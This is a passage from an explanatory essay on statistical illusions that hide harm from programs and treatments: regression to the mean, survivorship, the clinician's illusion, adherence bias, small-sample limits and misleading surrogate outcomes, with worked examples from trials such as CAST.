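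Kahneman and Tversky concluded that because people tend to reward others after good behavior and punish them after bad, regression alone will make punishment seem to work and reward seem to backfire. Harsh programs therefore look more effective to practitioners than they are. If a court sends a teenager on a prison visit just after his worst month, his next month will probably be quieter, but it probably would have been quieter after a friendly conversation too.

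The flight school is an anecdote, and neither account gives any figures. Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested the idea in a field experiment where subordinates' performance was entirely random, so neither punishment nor reward could affect it. In such a setting, a leader who punished every below-average result would see the next one improve about three times in four, and a leader who praised every above-average result would see the next one worsen equally often. The experiment only partly supported the prediction that leaders would come to believe in punishment, which suggests that people do not always draw the wrong lesson from regression.

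There is better evidence that people fail to expect regression. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 graduate students in psychology that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that a score is the sum of a true score and a random error. They asked the students for a range that was 95% likely to contain the person's true score. IQ tests have a mean of 100, so the best estimate of the true score is below 140. If the test had a reliability of 0.9, the best estimate would be 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136. But 73 of the students centered their range on 140. Only 24 shifted it toward the mean, and 11 shifted it above 140.

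Kahneman and Tversky put the flight instructors' problem to graduate students, and none suggested regression. The students proposed that praise might not work on pilots or might make them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had seen what they reported. The researchers thought the students had certainly studied regression but failed to recognise it outside the textbook example of fathers' and sons' heights.

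Experienced professionals also failed to allow for regression to the mean, at least in one setting. The Israeli army's Officer Selection Board assessed candidates over several days of tests and then, for this research, predicted each successful candidate's final grade in officer training. The assessors were highly experienced and knew from earlier research that their assessments correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later performance. At a correlation of 0.3, a candidate whose assessment is far above average has an expected grade less than a third as far above average, so the best predictions would have clustered near the average grade. In over 200 cases, however, the assessors predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as the school later awarded them, as if their assessments were strong predictors of performance.

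A practitioner makes a similar prediction when he assumes that a client in crisis would have stayed in crisis without his help, and he may hold it firmly. Kahneman and Tversky report that people are more confident when they predict complete failure than when they predict a middling result, although ignoring regression leads to the largest errors at the extremes. Their subjects were predicting performance rather than recovery from distress, so the parallel is plausible but unproven.

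People who notice a regression effect tend to look for a cause. Kahneman and Tversky mention a claim that training in reading facial expressions helps people who did badly on a first test and harms people who did well. On the distress scale, people who start at 70 will average 62 next time and people who start at 30 will average 38, even if nobody treats either group. A program may therefore seem to help its worst-off clients and harm its best-off ones without doing either.

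### When it makes good programs look bad

Prevention programs have the opposite problem, because they enrol children before the trouble starts. Suppose the mean problem-behavior score in an age group rises from 50 to 56 as the children become teenagers. If a program enrols typical children at 50 and lowers their later scores by 3 points, they will reach 53 instead of 56. The staff will see the children get worse, even though the program has halved the rise.

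Regression adds to this when a program deliberately picks children who are doing well. If the correlation is 0.6, children who enrol at 40 can expect to reach 56 + 0.6 × (−10) = 50 without the program. With it they would reach 47, so they would deteriorate by seven points despite the same three-point benefit.

Records of offending are an extreme case, because a child with no record cannot get a better one. Cabot's counselors took on boys before a first arrest, so they could expect some of the boys to get into trouble however good the program was.

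A comparison group does not always solve the problem. Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher examined this danger in a 1970 paper, *How Regression Artifacts in Quasi-Experimental Evaluations Can Mistakenly Make Compensatory Education Look Harmful*. Compensatory programs such as Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children in the United States, enroll the neediest children. Evaluators then draw a comparison group from untreated children in the same community, who are often more able on average. To make the groups look equal, they match each program child with an untreated child who has the same test score.

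Suppose that the program children come from a group that averages 40 on a school test and the untreated children from one that averages 50. Here a higher score is better, and the correlation between tests is 0.6 within each group. The evaluators match children who scored 45, and the program has no effect whatsoever:

| | Average of the group they come from | First score | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|---|
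| Program children | 40 | 45 | 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 43 |
| Untreated children | 50 | 45 | 50 − 0.6 × 5 = 47 |

A score of 45 was unusually high for the program children and unusually low for the untreated children. Each group moves back toward its own average, so a program with no effect appears to lower its children's scores by 4 points. A program that raised scores by 3 points would still look slightly harmful. Including all the children and adjusting statistically for their first scores gives the same false 4-point loss in this example, because the adjustment accounts for only 60% of the ten-point difference between the groups.

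The bias depends on how the children were enrolled. If staff had enrolled every child below a certain score, based only on that score, all the children would belong to a single population with a single mean. Children with the same first score would have the same expected second score, in or out of the program, and correctly adjusting for the first score would not create a false loss. Bias arises when enrolment also depends on something else that predicts later scores, such as poverty or a teacher's private worries.

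The error can also hide harm. If a program attracts the more able or more motivated families, the two rows of the table are swapped. A program that lowered scores by 3 points would then appear to raise them by 1 point. The Cambridge-Somerville study avoided this problem by using a coin toss to assign the boys in each pair. Both boys came from the same pool, so they could be expected to regress by the same amount.

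### When regression is not the explanation

Regression to the mean changes a group's average only if the group was selected for being extreme. If a school gives a program to every pupil in a year group, some will be having a bad month and others a good one, and these temporary differences cancel out. Individual pupils will still move toward the mean, but this will not change the group's average. The average may still change because the pupils mature or conditions at the school change.

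Selection also matters less if the staff measure clients again after accepting them and count progress from the second score. In the simple model, clients who scored 70 at referral would average 62 on the second test and, if the program had no effect, 62 again on a third. If the program added 3 points, the staff would see a three-point rise. This works less well if the bad spell that led to the referral is still fading at the second test, or if the staff drop clients whose second score is low, because dropping them selects for extreme scores again.

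Regression to the mean is small when a condition is very stable. An adult's height barely changes between measurements, and a patient who has been blind for ten years will rarely regain his sight by chance. If such a patient can see the day after an operation, regression and natural recovery are unlikely to explain the change.

Regression alone also can't move a group's average past the mean of the population it came from. If clients who enrolled at 70 later average 44, and the population mean is still 50, something else must explain at least the last 6 points, which could be natural recovery or the program. If they instead average 73, regression has hidden part of their deterioration. Regression alone should have brought them to 62, so the program may have done them about 11 points of harm, of which the practitioner sees only 3, unless the condition tends to get worse with time or something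 else has gone wrong in their lives.

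## Selective follow-up and survivorship

The regression calculations assumed that every client returned for a second measurement. In practice some clients don't return, and they tend to differ from those who do. *Selective follow-up* means learning the later outcomes of only some clients, when those clients differ from the rest. *Survivorship* means judging a program by the people who stayed in it, when leaving is related to doing badly.

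Selective follow-up and survivorship can occur separately. If a whole class finishes a course but the teacher later hears only from the pupils who write to thank her, her follow-up is selective even though nobody dropped out. To correct this, she needs to trace more pupils. If a clinic traces every former patient but advertises the recovery rate of only those who completed treatment, its follow-up is complete but survivorship still distorts the rate. The clinic already has the data to correct this and only needs to count everyone who started. The two problems usually occur together, because practitioners stop seeing clients who leave a program. The same happens when someone stops using an AI system.

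### The clients who left

Take a program that 100 people enter and 40 leave early:

| | People | Did well | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the program | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Left early | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Everyone who entered | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Similar people without the program | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The practitioner sees outcomes only for the 60 people who finished the program, and 75% of them did well. Among everyone who started, the success rate was 55%. Without the program it would have been 65%, so the program lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points.

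A comparison group would not have corrected her mistake. If she looked up how untreated people fare and found the 65%, she would conclude that her program raises the success rate by ten points. But the untreated group still includes the kind of people who would have left early, while her own figure excludes them. A fair comparison would compare the untreated group with everyone who entered the program, including those who left early.

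Usually nobody knows how the leavers fared, but the practitioner can still calculate the limits of the success rate. It is 45% if none of the 40 did well and 85% if all of them did. The gap between those limits always equals the share of clients who are missing, here 40 points. The program's effect is therefore between −20 and +20 points, and she cannot narrow that range using her records. The program matches the untreated rate only if 20 of the 40 leavers did well, so anyone who thinks it helps must think that more than half of them did.

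She could narrow the range by making an assumption about the leavers, but even one that seems cautious can exclude the true rate. If she assumes that they did at best as well as the finishers and at worst half as well, she gets a success rate between 60% and 75%, and an effect between −5 and +10 percentage points. In the example, the leavers did only a third as well as the finishers, so the true rate of 55% is below her range.

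Missing people in the comparison group widen the limits again. If the researchers could trace only 80 of the 100 untreated people, and 52 of those did well, the success rate for the whole untreated group could be from 52% to 72%. The program's effect could then be from −27 to +33 percentage points.

The same arithmetic shows how far some of the earlier studies can be relied on. In the Virginia trial of prison visits, 42% of the participants had dropped out by the nine-month follow-up. If the losses were similar in both groups, the lowest and highest possible effects are about 84 percentage points apart. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, by contrast, Joan McCord found all but 5 treated men and 7 controls. Even if the missing treated men had all done well and the missing controls had all done badly, the ten-point gap in seriously bad outcomes would shrink by only about 3 points.

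The evidence that the men thought well of their counselors comes from less complete follow-up. About two thirds of the men McCord traced answered her questions, and those with warm memories may have been more willing to reply. About two thirds of the treated men reportedly felt the program had helped. If that figure covers only those who answered, and the treated men answered as often as the rest, the share of all treated men who felt helped could be anywhere from 44% to 78%.

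Before-and-after records can show change only in clients who have a later score, so they miss those who leave before one is taken. *Practice-Based Evidence*, an account of 45 years of psychotherapy in one private practice, compared 28 reviews of randomised trials with 18 reviews of studies that measured change within treated patients. The average effect was much larger in the studies of treated patients, and the paper concluded that trials have greatly underestimated how much a patient improves. But a trial subtracts the improvement of the untreated group, and a careful one also counts the patients who dropped out, so studies of treated patients alone should show a larger effect even if the trials were exactly right.

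### Why selected cases keep confidence high

Practitioners rarely hear about a representative sample of their former clients. In the example, 55 of the 100 entrants did well and 45 did not. A counselor whose grateful clients send cards might have an 80% chance of hearing about each success and a 20% chance of hearing about each failure. She will then hear about 44 successes and 9 failures, a success rate of 83%. A probation officer may have the reverse experience, because the police tell him about new arrests but nobody tells him when a former client stays out of trouble. With the two chances swapped, he will hear about 11 successes and 36 failures, a success rate of 23%. In general, the odds of success among the cases a practitioner hears about are the true odds multiplied by the chance of hearing about a success and divided by the chance of hearing about a failure.

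Earlier studies had found that experts often predict poorly, and that in clinical settings their predictions sometimes have no validity at all. In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained why experts can stay confident in their judgment instead of learning this from experience. They started from the fact that people make judgments in order to act on them. An employer, for example, hires the applicants who look promising and rejects the rest. He finds out how the people he hired perform, but almost never how the people he rejected would have performed, so he can't tell whether he chose well.

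The employer's record may still look good. The success rate among the people he hires depends partly on his skill and partly on how common success is among all applicants. If most applicants would do the job well, an employer who hired at random would be right most of the time. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on how often a person gets positive and negative feedback and on how much each matters to them. Someone who sees many more successes than failures will therefore grow more confident with experience, even if his choices are no better than random.

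The argument carries over to a counselor who chooses her clients. Each year 100 people apply to her program, and she accepts the 40 whom she expects to benefit most. Her predictions are worthless, 80% of such people recover within a year on their own, and her program lowers that to 70%:

| | Accepted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | 28 | 48 |
| Did badly | 12 | 12 |

She sees more than two successes for every failure, and each success seems to confirm both her choice of client and her program. After ten years she has 280 successes to remember. Over the same period, 480 of the 600 people she turned away have also done well, but they don't come back to tell her. If she had followed up all 600, their outcomes could have filled the empty row in her table, but only because she chose clients no better than chance.

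Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that acting on a judgment can change the outcome. An employer who trains and encourages the people he hires makes his prediction more likely to come true. The counselor's help makes her prediction less likely to come true. Without her, 32 of her 40 clients would have done well, but only 28 did, and she has no way to notice the four missing successes.

This theory explains how unearned confidence could last, but it doesn't show how confident counselors are. It also applies less well to practitioners who don't choose their clients. Probation officers, for example, make no prediction when they accept a client. They do still choose whom to recommend for early release or a special scheme, and they see only what follows from the choice they made.

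### Caseloads full of long-term clients

Clients also leave because they have recovered, and those who remain then make outcomes look worse than they are. In 1984, Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen called this the *clinician's illusion* and used it to explain why clinicians tend to be more pessimistic than researchers about the long-term course of conditions such as schizophrenia and alcoholism. Clinicians see people who are currently ill, and long-lasting cases make up a far larger share of that group than of everyone who ever becomes ill.

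The size of the distortion depends on how long each kind of client stays. Imagine a clinic that takes on ten new clients a month. Eight recover and leave after two months, and two stay for two years:

| | New clients each month | Months each one stays | Clients on the books at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recoveries | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Long-term clients | 2 | 24 | 48 |

Only 20% of the people who come to the clinic need long-term help, but they make up 75% of its caseload (48 of 64). A therapist who judged the condition by her current patients would think it usually lasts for years, although four out of five people recover within two months.

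*The clinician's illusion and the psychotherapy practice* (1994) describes the same imbalance in psychotherapy, where most patients use relatively few sessions but most of a clinician's time goes to longer-term cases. In its mathematical model of a practice filling up, the mix of cases settles fairly quickly, after which only a limited number of weekly appointments are open to new patients. An established therapist therefore has few openings for patients who would recover and leave.

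*The role of chronic disorders in psychotherapy* (Linden, 2022) reports interviews with 131 psychotherapists about 322 of their outpatients. More than half of the patients (54.5%) had been ill for over a decade, and the therapists judged that 79% of the disorders were chronic or recurring. These figures count against the common assumption, which Linden wanted to check, that psychotherapists see mainly mild disorders. But the patients probably came from the therapists' current caseloads, and if so, the figures would be a poor guide to the prospects of someone about to start therapy. In the imaginary clinic, a survey of current clients would find 75% long-term cases, while a survey of new clients would find 20%.

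The illusion can make a good program look bad, but it can also make a program's harm easy to explain away. If the clinic adopted a therapy that turned one of the eight quick recoveries each month into a two-year case, the number of long-term cases would rise by half. The caseload would grow to 86 people, of whom 72 (84%) would be long-term. The therapist would find her clients a little harder to treat than before, and she could easily attribute that to their condition.

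A therapy that did some good could look nearly the same. If the quick recoveries took one month instead of two, the caseload would fall to 8 + 48 = 56 people, 86% of them long-term. The total would distinguish the two cases, since the harmful therapy raises it to 86 people. But a busy clinic fills its free places from the waiting list and turns people away when it is full, so the total may hardly change. The therapist would do better to follow everyone who started in a given month and record how long each took to recover.

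### Patients who took their placebo

When people leave because they are getting worse, those who remain will look healthy whatever the treatment does. The best-known evidence comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. The trial enrolled men at 53 centers between 1966 and 1969 and randomly assigned each to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, lowers cholesterol, but it made no significant difference to the number of men who died within five years.

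Some men had taken their capsules faithfully and others had not, so the researchers checked whether clofibrate had worked for those who really took it. Clinic staff had questioned the men or counted leftover capsules at each visit, and the researchers counted a man as a good taker if he took at least 80% of what the doctors had prescribed. The table gives the share who died within five years, along with results from a later trial of aspirin, both from James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*:

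| Trial | Treatment | Deaths, all patients | Deaths, good takers | Deaths, poor takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project | Clofibrate | 18.2% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Coronary Drug Project | Placebo | 19.4% | 15.1% | 28.2% |
| Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study | Aspirin | 10.9% | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study | Placebo | 9.7% | 5.1% | 22.0% |

Men who regularly took a placebo did just as well as men who regularly took clofibrate, and the gap between good and poor takers was larger in the placebo group. A capsule with no active ingredient cannot have prevented those deaths, so the good and poor takers must have differed in some other way. Without the placebo results, the clofibrate row could be mistaken for proof that the drug saves the lives of men who take it.

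In the aspirin trial, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on the placebo, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A doctor who followed only the patients who took their aspirin reliably would have seen 6.1% of them die. Aspirin would seem to have cut deaths by more than a third, since 9.7% of all placebo patients died. Selective follow-up like this could hide the harm from a drug that killed a few patients in every hundred.

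Even the Coronary Drug Project's comparison of men who took their capsules regularly and men who did not left out some men. The trial assigned 2,789 men to the placebo, and 20.9% of them died within five years, but the comparison covers only 2,695. Subtracting the deaths in the comparison from those in the full placebo group implies that about 60 of the 94 omitted men died, or nearly two thirds. Many of them probably died too early for the staff to judge how well they took their capsules.

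The obvious explanation for the gap is that conscientious people look after themselves in other ways too. The original 1980 analysis adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as the men's health. After adjustment, the gap between men who took the placebo reliably and those who didn't shrank only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many statisticians took this as a warning that no adjustment could make people who complete a treatment comparable with those who don't.

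Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalyzed the data and traced much of the mortality gap between good and poor takers to how missed visits were recorded. The original researchers had recorded a man who missed a visit as taking no capsules. But men who had just missed a visit were dying at about 1.8 times the rate of the others, so this rule classified some dying men as poor takers. Murray and Hernán assumed that a man who missed a visit was still taking his capsules as before, and they excluded men who missed more than three checks in a row. The gap was then 11.0 points, and 7.0 after they adjusted for the men's condition at the start.

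Murray and Hernán next adjusted for changes in each man's health during the trial. Men who developed heart failure or angina, for example, were more likely to take too few capsules. They gave extra weight to men with the same symptoms who kept taking their capsules, so that these men could stand in for the ones who stopped. The gap fell to 2.5 points, with a plausible range from −2.1 to 7.0. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because men took fewer capsules as they became sicker, although the range is wide enough that character or habits may also have contributed.

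The result is encouraging for researchers but of little use to most practitioners. It required recording each man's health every four months for years, even after he stopped taking his capsules. A counselor rarely has notes on a client after the last appointment. She also has no placebo group to reveal the problem, although clients leave for much the same reasons. A teenager in trouble with the police or a client whose depression has worsened may stop coming.

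Other drug trials have shown the same pattern. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) combined eight studies with 19,633 people on placebos and found that those who took their pills reliably had about half the odds of dying of those who didn't (an odds ratio of 0.56). The ratio for drugs known to be beneficial was almost identical, at 0.55. A doctor who sees that patients who take a drug reliably live longer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the drug is helping them.

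Harmful drugs gave the opposite result. Patients who took them reliably had nearly three times the odds of dying of those who did not, and Simpson and colleagues suggested that comparing the two groups could help expose a dangerous treatment sooner. The same comparison could help practitioners, since it is a warning sign if clients who stay do worse than those who leave. But the estimate rests on two trials with a total of 53 deaths, and the plausible range for the odds ratio is 1.04 to 8.11. The James Lind Library article adds that another analysis of one of those trials found no relation between taking the drug and the outcome. If a program does only moderate harm, the tendency of people in trouble to leave could easily outweigh that harm in the comparison, so good results among those who stay don't show that the program is safe.

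Seligman's *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* summarised a 1995 survey by the magazine *Consumer Reports*, in which people who had long-term therapy did considerably better than people who had short-term therapy. Longer therapy may work better, but patients may also have stayed because it was going well and left because it was not. On the other hand, patients who recovered quickly would have left early too, which would make short-term therapy look better. The survey also found that patients did worse when their insurance limited the length of therapy or the choice of therapist. This finding avoids part of the problem, because an insurer's limit does not depend on how well the therapy is going. But people with restrictive policies may differ from others in income or health.

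### Programs that closed

Whole programs can also go unobserved. The management researcher Jerker Denrell made this argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other firms, but they can watch only those that still exist, and books and business magazines concentrate on the most successful survivors. A risky practice can therefore appear to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average, because the firms it ruined are missing from the sample.

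According to an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. It struck Denrell that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. A founder who persists with a bad idea and persuades others to fund it can lose much more than one who gives up early.

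Denrell's argument applies to social programs if the ones with bad results are more likely to close. Imagine 200 mentoring schemes, 100 run on a cautious plan and 100 on a bold one. Each cautious scheme has a success rate of 60%. The bold plan depends more on the mentors, so 50 of the bold schemes reach 80% and the other 50 only 30%, an average of 55%. The 50 bad schemes lose their funding and close. A visitor who tours the surviving schemes will find 80% success under the bold plan and 60% under the cautious one, even if the staff report their results honestly. If she then starts a bold scheme of her own, she can expect a success rate of 55% on average, compared with 60% for a cautious one.

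How often this happens depends on why programs close. If funders cut programs at random, or because a grant ran out, the survivors are a fair sample of all the programs. If funders cut the unpopular ones, the survivors will be the best-liked programs, which may not be the ones that helped most. Staff, parents and participants were enthusiastic about prison visits, so a funder who relied on popularity would have kept them.

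A single practitioner's career can produce a related bias. Denrell points out that people avoid options that have turned out badly for them, and so gain less experience with them. A therapist who tries a new method on three clients who all happen to do badly will probably drop it and never learn whether she was unlucky. If the three happen to do well, she will continue, and can correct her first impression as she sees more cases. She may therefore permanently abandon a good method that starts badly and keep using an older one that may be worse.

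### The boys dropped in 1942

During the war, the Cambridge-Somerville study shrank from 325 pairs of boys to 253, which would have distorted any judgment based on the boys who remained. According to Welsh and colleagues, the staff chose whom to drop based partly on how well a boy cooperated with his counselor, how much effort the counselor had already put in, and whether the family had moved too far away. Berleman instead says the number fell because counselors "retired" boys who seemed to need little help, leaving 257 by the summer of 1942.

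The two accounts imply opposite things about what a counselor would have seen. If the staff dropped the uncooperative boys, those who remained would have seemed to be doing better than the original group. If they dropped the easy boys, the remaining caseload would have looked worse, much as in the clinician's illusion. Both may have happened, since staff who need to save time have reason to drop boys who refuse help as well as boys who don't need it. Counselors saw even fewer boys after the program began letting them go at 17 in 1943, and only 75 were left when it closed in 1945. The staff also changed, with 19 counselors working on the program over its life but never more than ten at once.

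The study itself had better protection, because the staff dropped each boy's matched control along with him. To see how this helps, take 100 pairs in which 20 of the treated boys are uncooperative, and suppose that the program does harm:

| | Treated boys later convicted | Their matched controls later convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 pairs with a cooperative treated boy | 28 (35%) | 20 (25%) |
| 20 pairs with an uncooperative treated boy | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
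| All 100 pairs | 40 (40%) | 30 (30%) |

The program raises the conviction rate from 30% to 40%. If the staff drop the 20 uncooperative boys, the rate among the 80 boys the counselors still know is only 35%, although no boy's life has improved. A researcher who compared those 80 boys with all 100 controls would find a gap of 5 points, half the true harm. If the researcher also dropped the 20 controls matched to the uncooperative boys, the control rate would be 25% and the gap would be ten points again.

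This protection was incomplete. The controls had no counselor, so the staff couldn't match boys on cooperation, only on traits measured beforehand. If none of those traits were related to cooperation, the controls matched with uncooperative boys would be convicted at the same 30% rate as the other controls. Dropping them would leave 24 of 80 controls convicted, still 30%, and the gap would shrink to 5 points, just as if they had stayed in.

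The cut probably removed both uncooperative boys and easy ones. Dropping uncooperative boys would tend to make the program look less harmful than it was, and retiring easy boys would make it look more harmful. The remaining pairs were similar on measured traits, but they may still have differed in something the staff never measured. However, the cut cannot explain why more treated boys than controls had repeated police contacts by 1946, because those records cover all 325 boys in each group.

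## Harm too rare or too late for one caseload to show

Suppose a counselor has avoided every problem described so far. A coin toss decides which of her clients enter the program, so she has a fair comparison group, and she traces everyone in both groups. She may still miss serious harm, because she has too few clients to distinguish it from chance.

### How many clients it takes

Suppose 20% of people do badly without a practitioner's program and 25% do badly with it. That is a lot of harm, one additional bad outcome for every 20 clients. Cabot's counselors had about 32 boys each. If she compared 32 people in the program with 32 outside it, she should expect 8 bad outcomes in the program group and 6.4 in the other, a difference of 1.6. But luck alone will often make two groups of this size differ by three or four. In about 37% of such comparisons, the program group would have no more bad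 outcomes than the other, including about 26% in which it would have fewer.

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who do badly in the two groups. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researcher will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often she will accept missing a real difference. The usual 5% limit on false alarms gives z₁ = 1.96, and researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, called 80% *power* (z₂ = 0.84). For a rise from 20% to 25%:

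*n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090*

To detect the harm, the counselor would need about 1,090 clients in the program and another 1,090 outside it. At 32 new clients a year, she would need 34 years to fill the program group alone. With 32 people in each group, she would have about an 8% chance of getting a statistically significant result, barely more than the 5% chance if the program had no effect.

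The difference between the groups is squared in the formula, so small harms take far more people to detect than large ones. Rare outcomes also need large groups, even if the program doubles them:

| Bad outcomes without the program | Bad outcomes with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

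Someone watching for harm may prefer a more sensitive test. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that the usual convention treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect, and that its originator never meant it as a universal rule. But even if the counselor tests only for harm and accepts a false alarm one time in five, she needs about 390 people in each group.

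The Cambridge-Somerville study was itself somewhat small. The formula gives about 360 men per group as the number needed to detect a rise in seriously bad outcomes from 32% to 42%, the gap McCord found. The study had 253 per group. A counselor with 32 boys could have expected about 13 bad outcomes instead of 10.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many doctors used drugs to make their patients' heartbeats more regular. After a heart attack, the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, often contract too early. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with such irregular rhythms have almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the premature beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. A doctor could confirm the suppression with a portable heart recorder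 (a Holter monitor).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for more serious heartbeat disturbances, but doctors also gave them to patients with few or no symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989, according to Maloney (1989) in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the danger that the drugs would worsen an irregular heartbeat.

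Heart specialists knew about this danger from experience. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey answered by 65 university cardiologists, 98% had seen a drug of this general type worsen a patient's arrhythmia. But they could not tell from these cases whether the drugs caused more deaths than they prevented.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to show any effect on deaths, as Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* notes. It then set up the much larger trial of that name, known as CAST. The participants had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether one would suppress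 the beats. This worked for 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited by March 1989. The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo in the main trial, so every patient in the comparison had already shown the response that doctors took as proof that the drug was working.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs that month. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients given the drugs.

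The result applies to patients who have had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since extended the warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence. For patients like those in the trial, however, the harm is about as well established as any in medicine.

### What a doctor with 20 patients would have seen

Consider a doctor who had 20 such patients on one of the drugs for ten months. At the trial's rates, he could expect 20 × 0.083 = 1.7 deaths, compared with 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 without the drug. The drug would have killed one of his patients, on average. These are the chances of each result:

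| Deaths among 20 patients | On the drugs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 49% | 85% |
| Two | 28% | 12% |
| Three or more | 23% | 3% |

Even if he knew the correct death rate without the drug, he would miss the harm about three times in four. Two deaths should not alarm him, because two or more would occur about 15% of the time without the drug. Three would be a reasonable warning, but he has only a 23% chance of seeing that many.

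Real doctors did not know the death rate to expect without the drugs, and past experience suggested one that was too high. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) notes that the placebo patients died at a low rate compared with patients in earlier studies. If a doctor expected 8% of his patients to die within ten months regardless of treatment, the death rate on the drugs would have looked normal to him.

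He could learn little from the deaths themselves. Most were from arrhythmia, which is how he would have expected some of these patients to die without treatment. A few cases can be enough to expose a drug that causes a distinctive injury, but these drugs caused more deaths of a common kind. He would have seen no warning in the survivors either, since fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common on the drugs and the placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival rates of 90% on the drugs and 95% on the placebo. At those rates, he would typically have had 18 of 20 patients alive after a year instead of 19, most of them with visibly steadier heartbeats.

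### When the visible sign improves and the patient does worse

Doctors had been using the premature beats as a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. They had good evidence that patients with these beats were more likely to die and that the drugs suppressed the beats. This doesn't prove that the drugs prevent deaths. The beats may simply be a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case suppressing them leaves the damage as it was. A drug can also affect survival in ways that have nothing to do with the sign:

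*effect on deaths = effect through the sign + effect by other routes*

Suppose 35 of every 1,000 patients would die without treatment. If suppressing the beats prevents 10 of these deaths but the drug causes 58 others, 83 patients will die. The doctors would be right that premature beats are dangerous, but the drug would still more than double deaths. The totals of 35 and 83 match the trial's death rates, but the 10 and 58 are invented, because nobody knew exactly how the drugs killed people.

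*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) calls it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule it out:

1. People with a better sign tend to have a better outcome, with or without the treatment.
2. The treatment improves the sign.
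3. Among people with the same sign, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

A doctor can often check the second condition in his own patients, and he can partly check the first by seeing whether patients with a better sign do better. To check the third, he would have to compare treated patients who now have few premature beats with untreated patients who have equally few. If he treats everyone with the disorder, he again has no untreated patients for comparison. A treatment that fails the third condition may still do good overall if improving the sign helps patients enough, but he can't assume that it does.

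Fleming and DeMets collected other heart drugs that improved a sign or symptom but increased deaths:

| Drug | What improved | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine | 50% of patients still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25% without it | 2.9%, compared with 0.8% |
| Lidocaine | About a third less ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | About a third more deaths |
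| Milrinone | The heart pumped more blood and patients could exercise more | 29%, compared with 23% |
| Flosequinan | Patients could exercise more | 43% higher risk |

A doctor who treats 20 patients with quinidine can expect ten to have a normal rhythm after a year, instead of five without it, and about 0.6 deaths instead of 0.2. One patient in four benefits, but there is only about one additional death for every 48 patients, so the doctor could treat 40 patients and quite possibly see only the benefit.

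Surrogates are sometimes reliable. Fleming and DeMets also describe a trial in which simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%, and another in which treatment starting with diuretics, which lower blood pressure, cut deaths by 17%. But doctors needed trials that counted deaths to know which surrogates they could trust, and for which drugs, because earlier drugs had lowered cholesterol without making people live longer.

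Practitioners in social programs also rely on surrogates, such as attendance or a better attitude. The California teenagers who visited a prison had better attitudes than the controls but were more likely to be arrested. Teenagers with better attitudes may well commit less crime in general, but the visits could still have increased crime in another way, for example by giving a boy a reputation to live up to.

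### Harm after the last appointment

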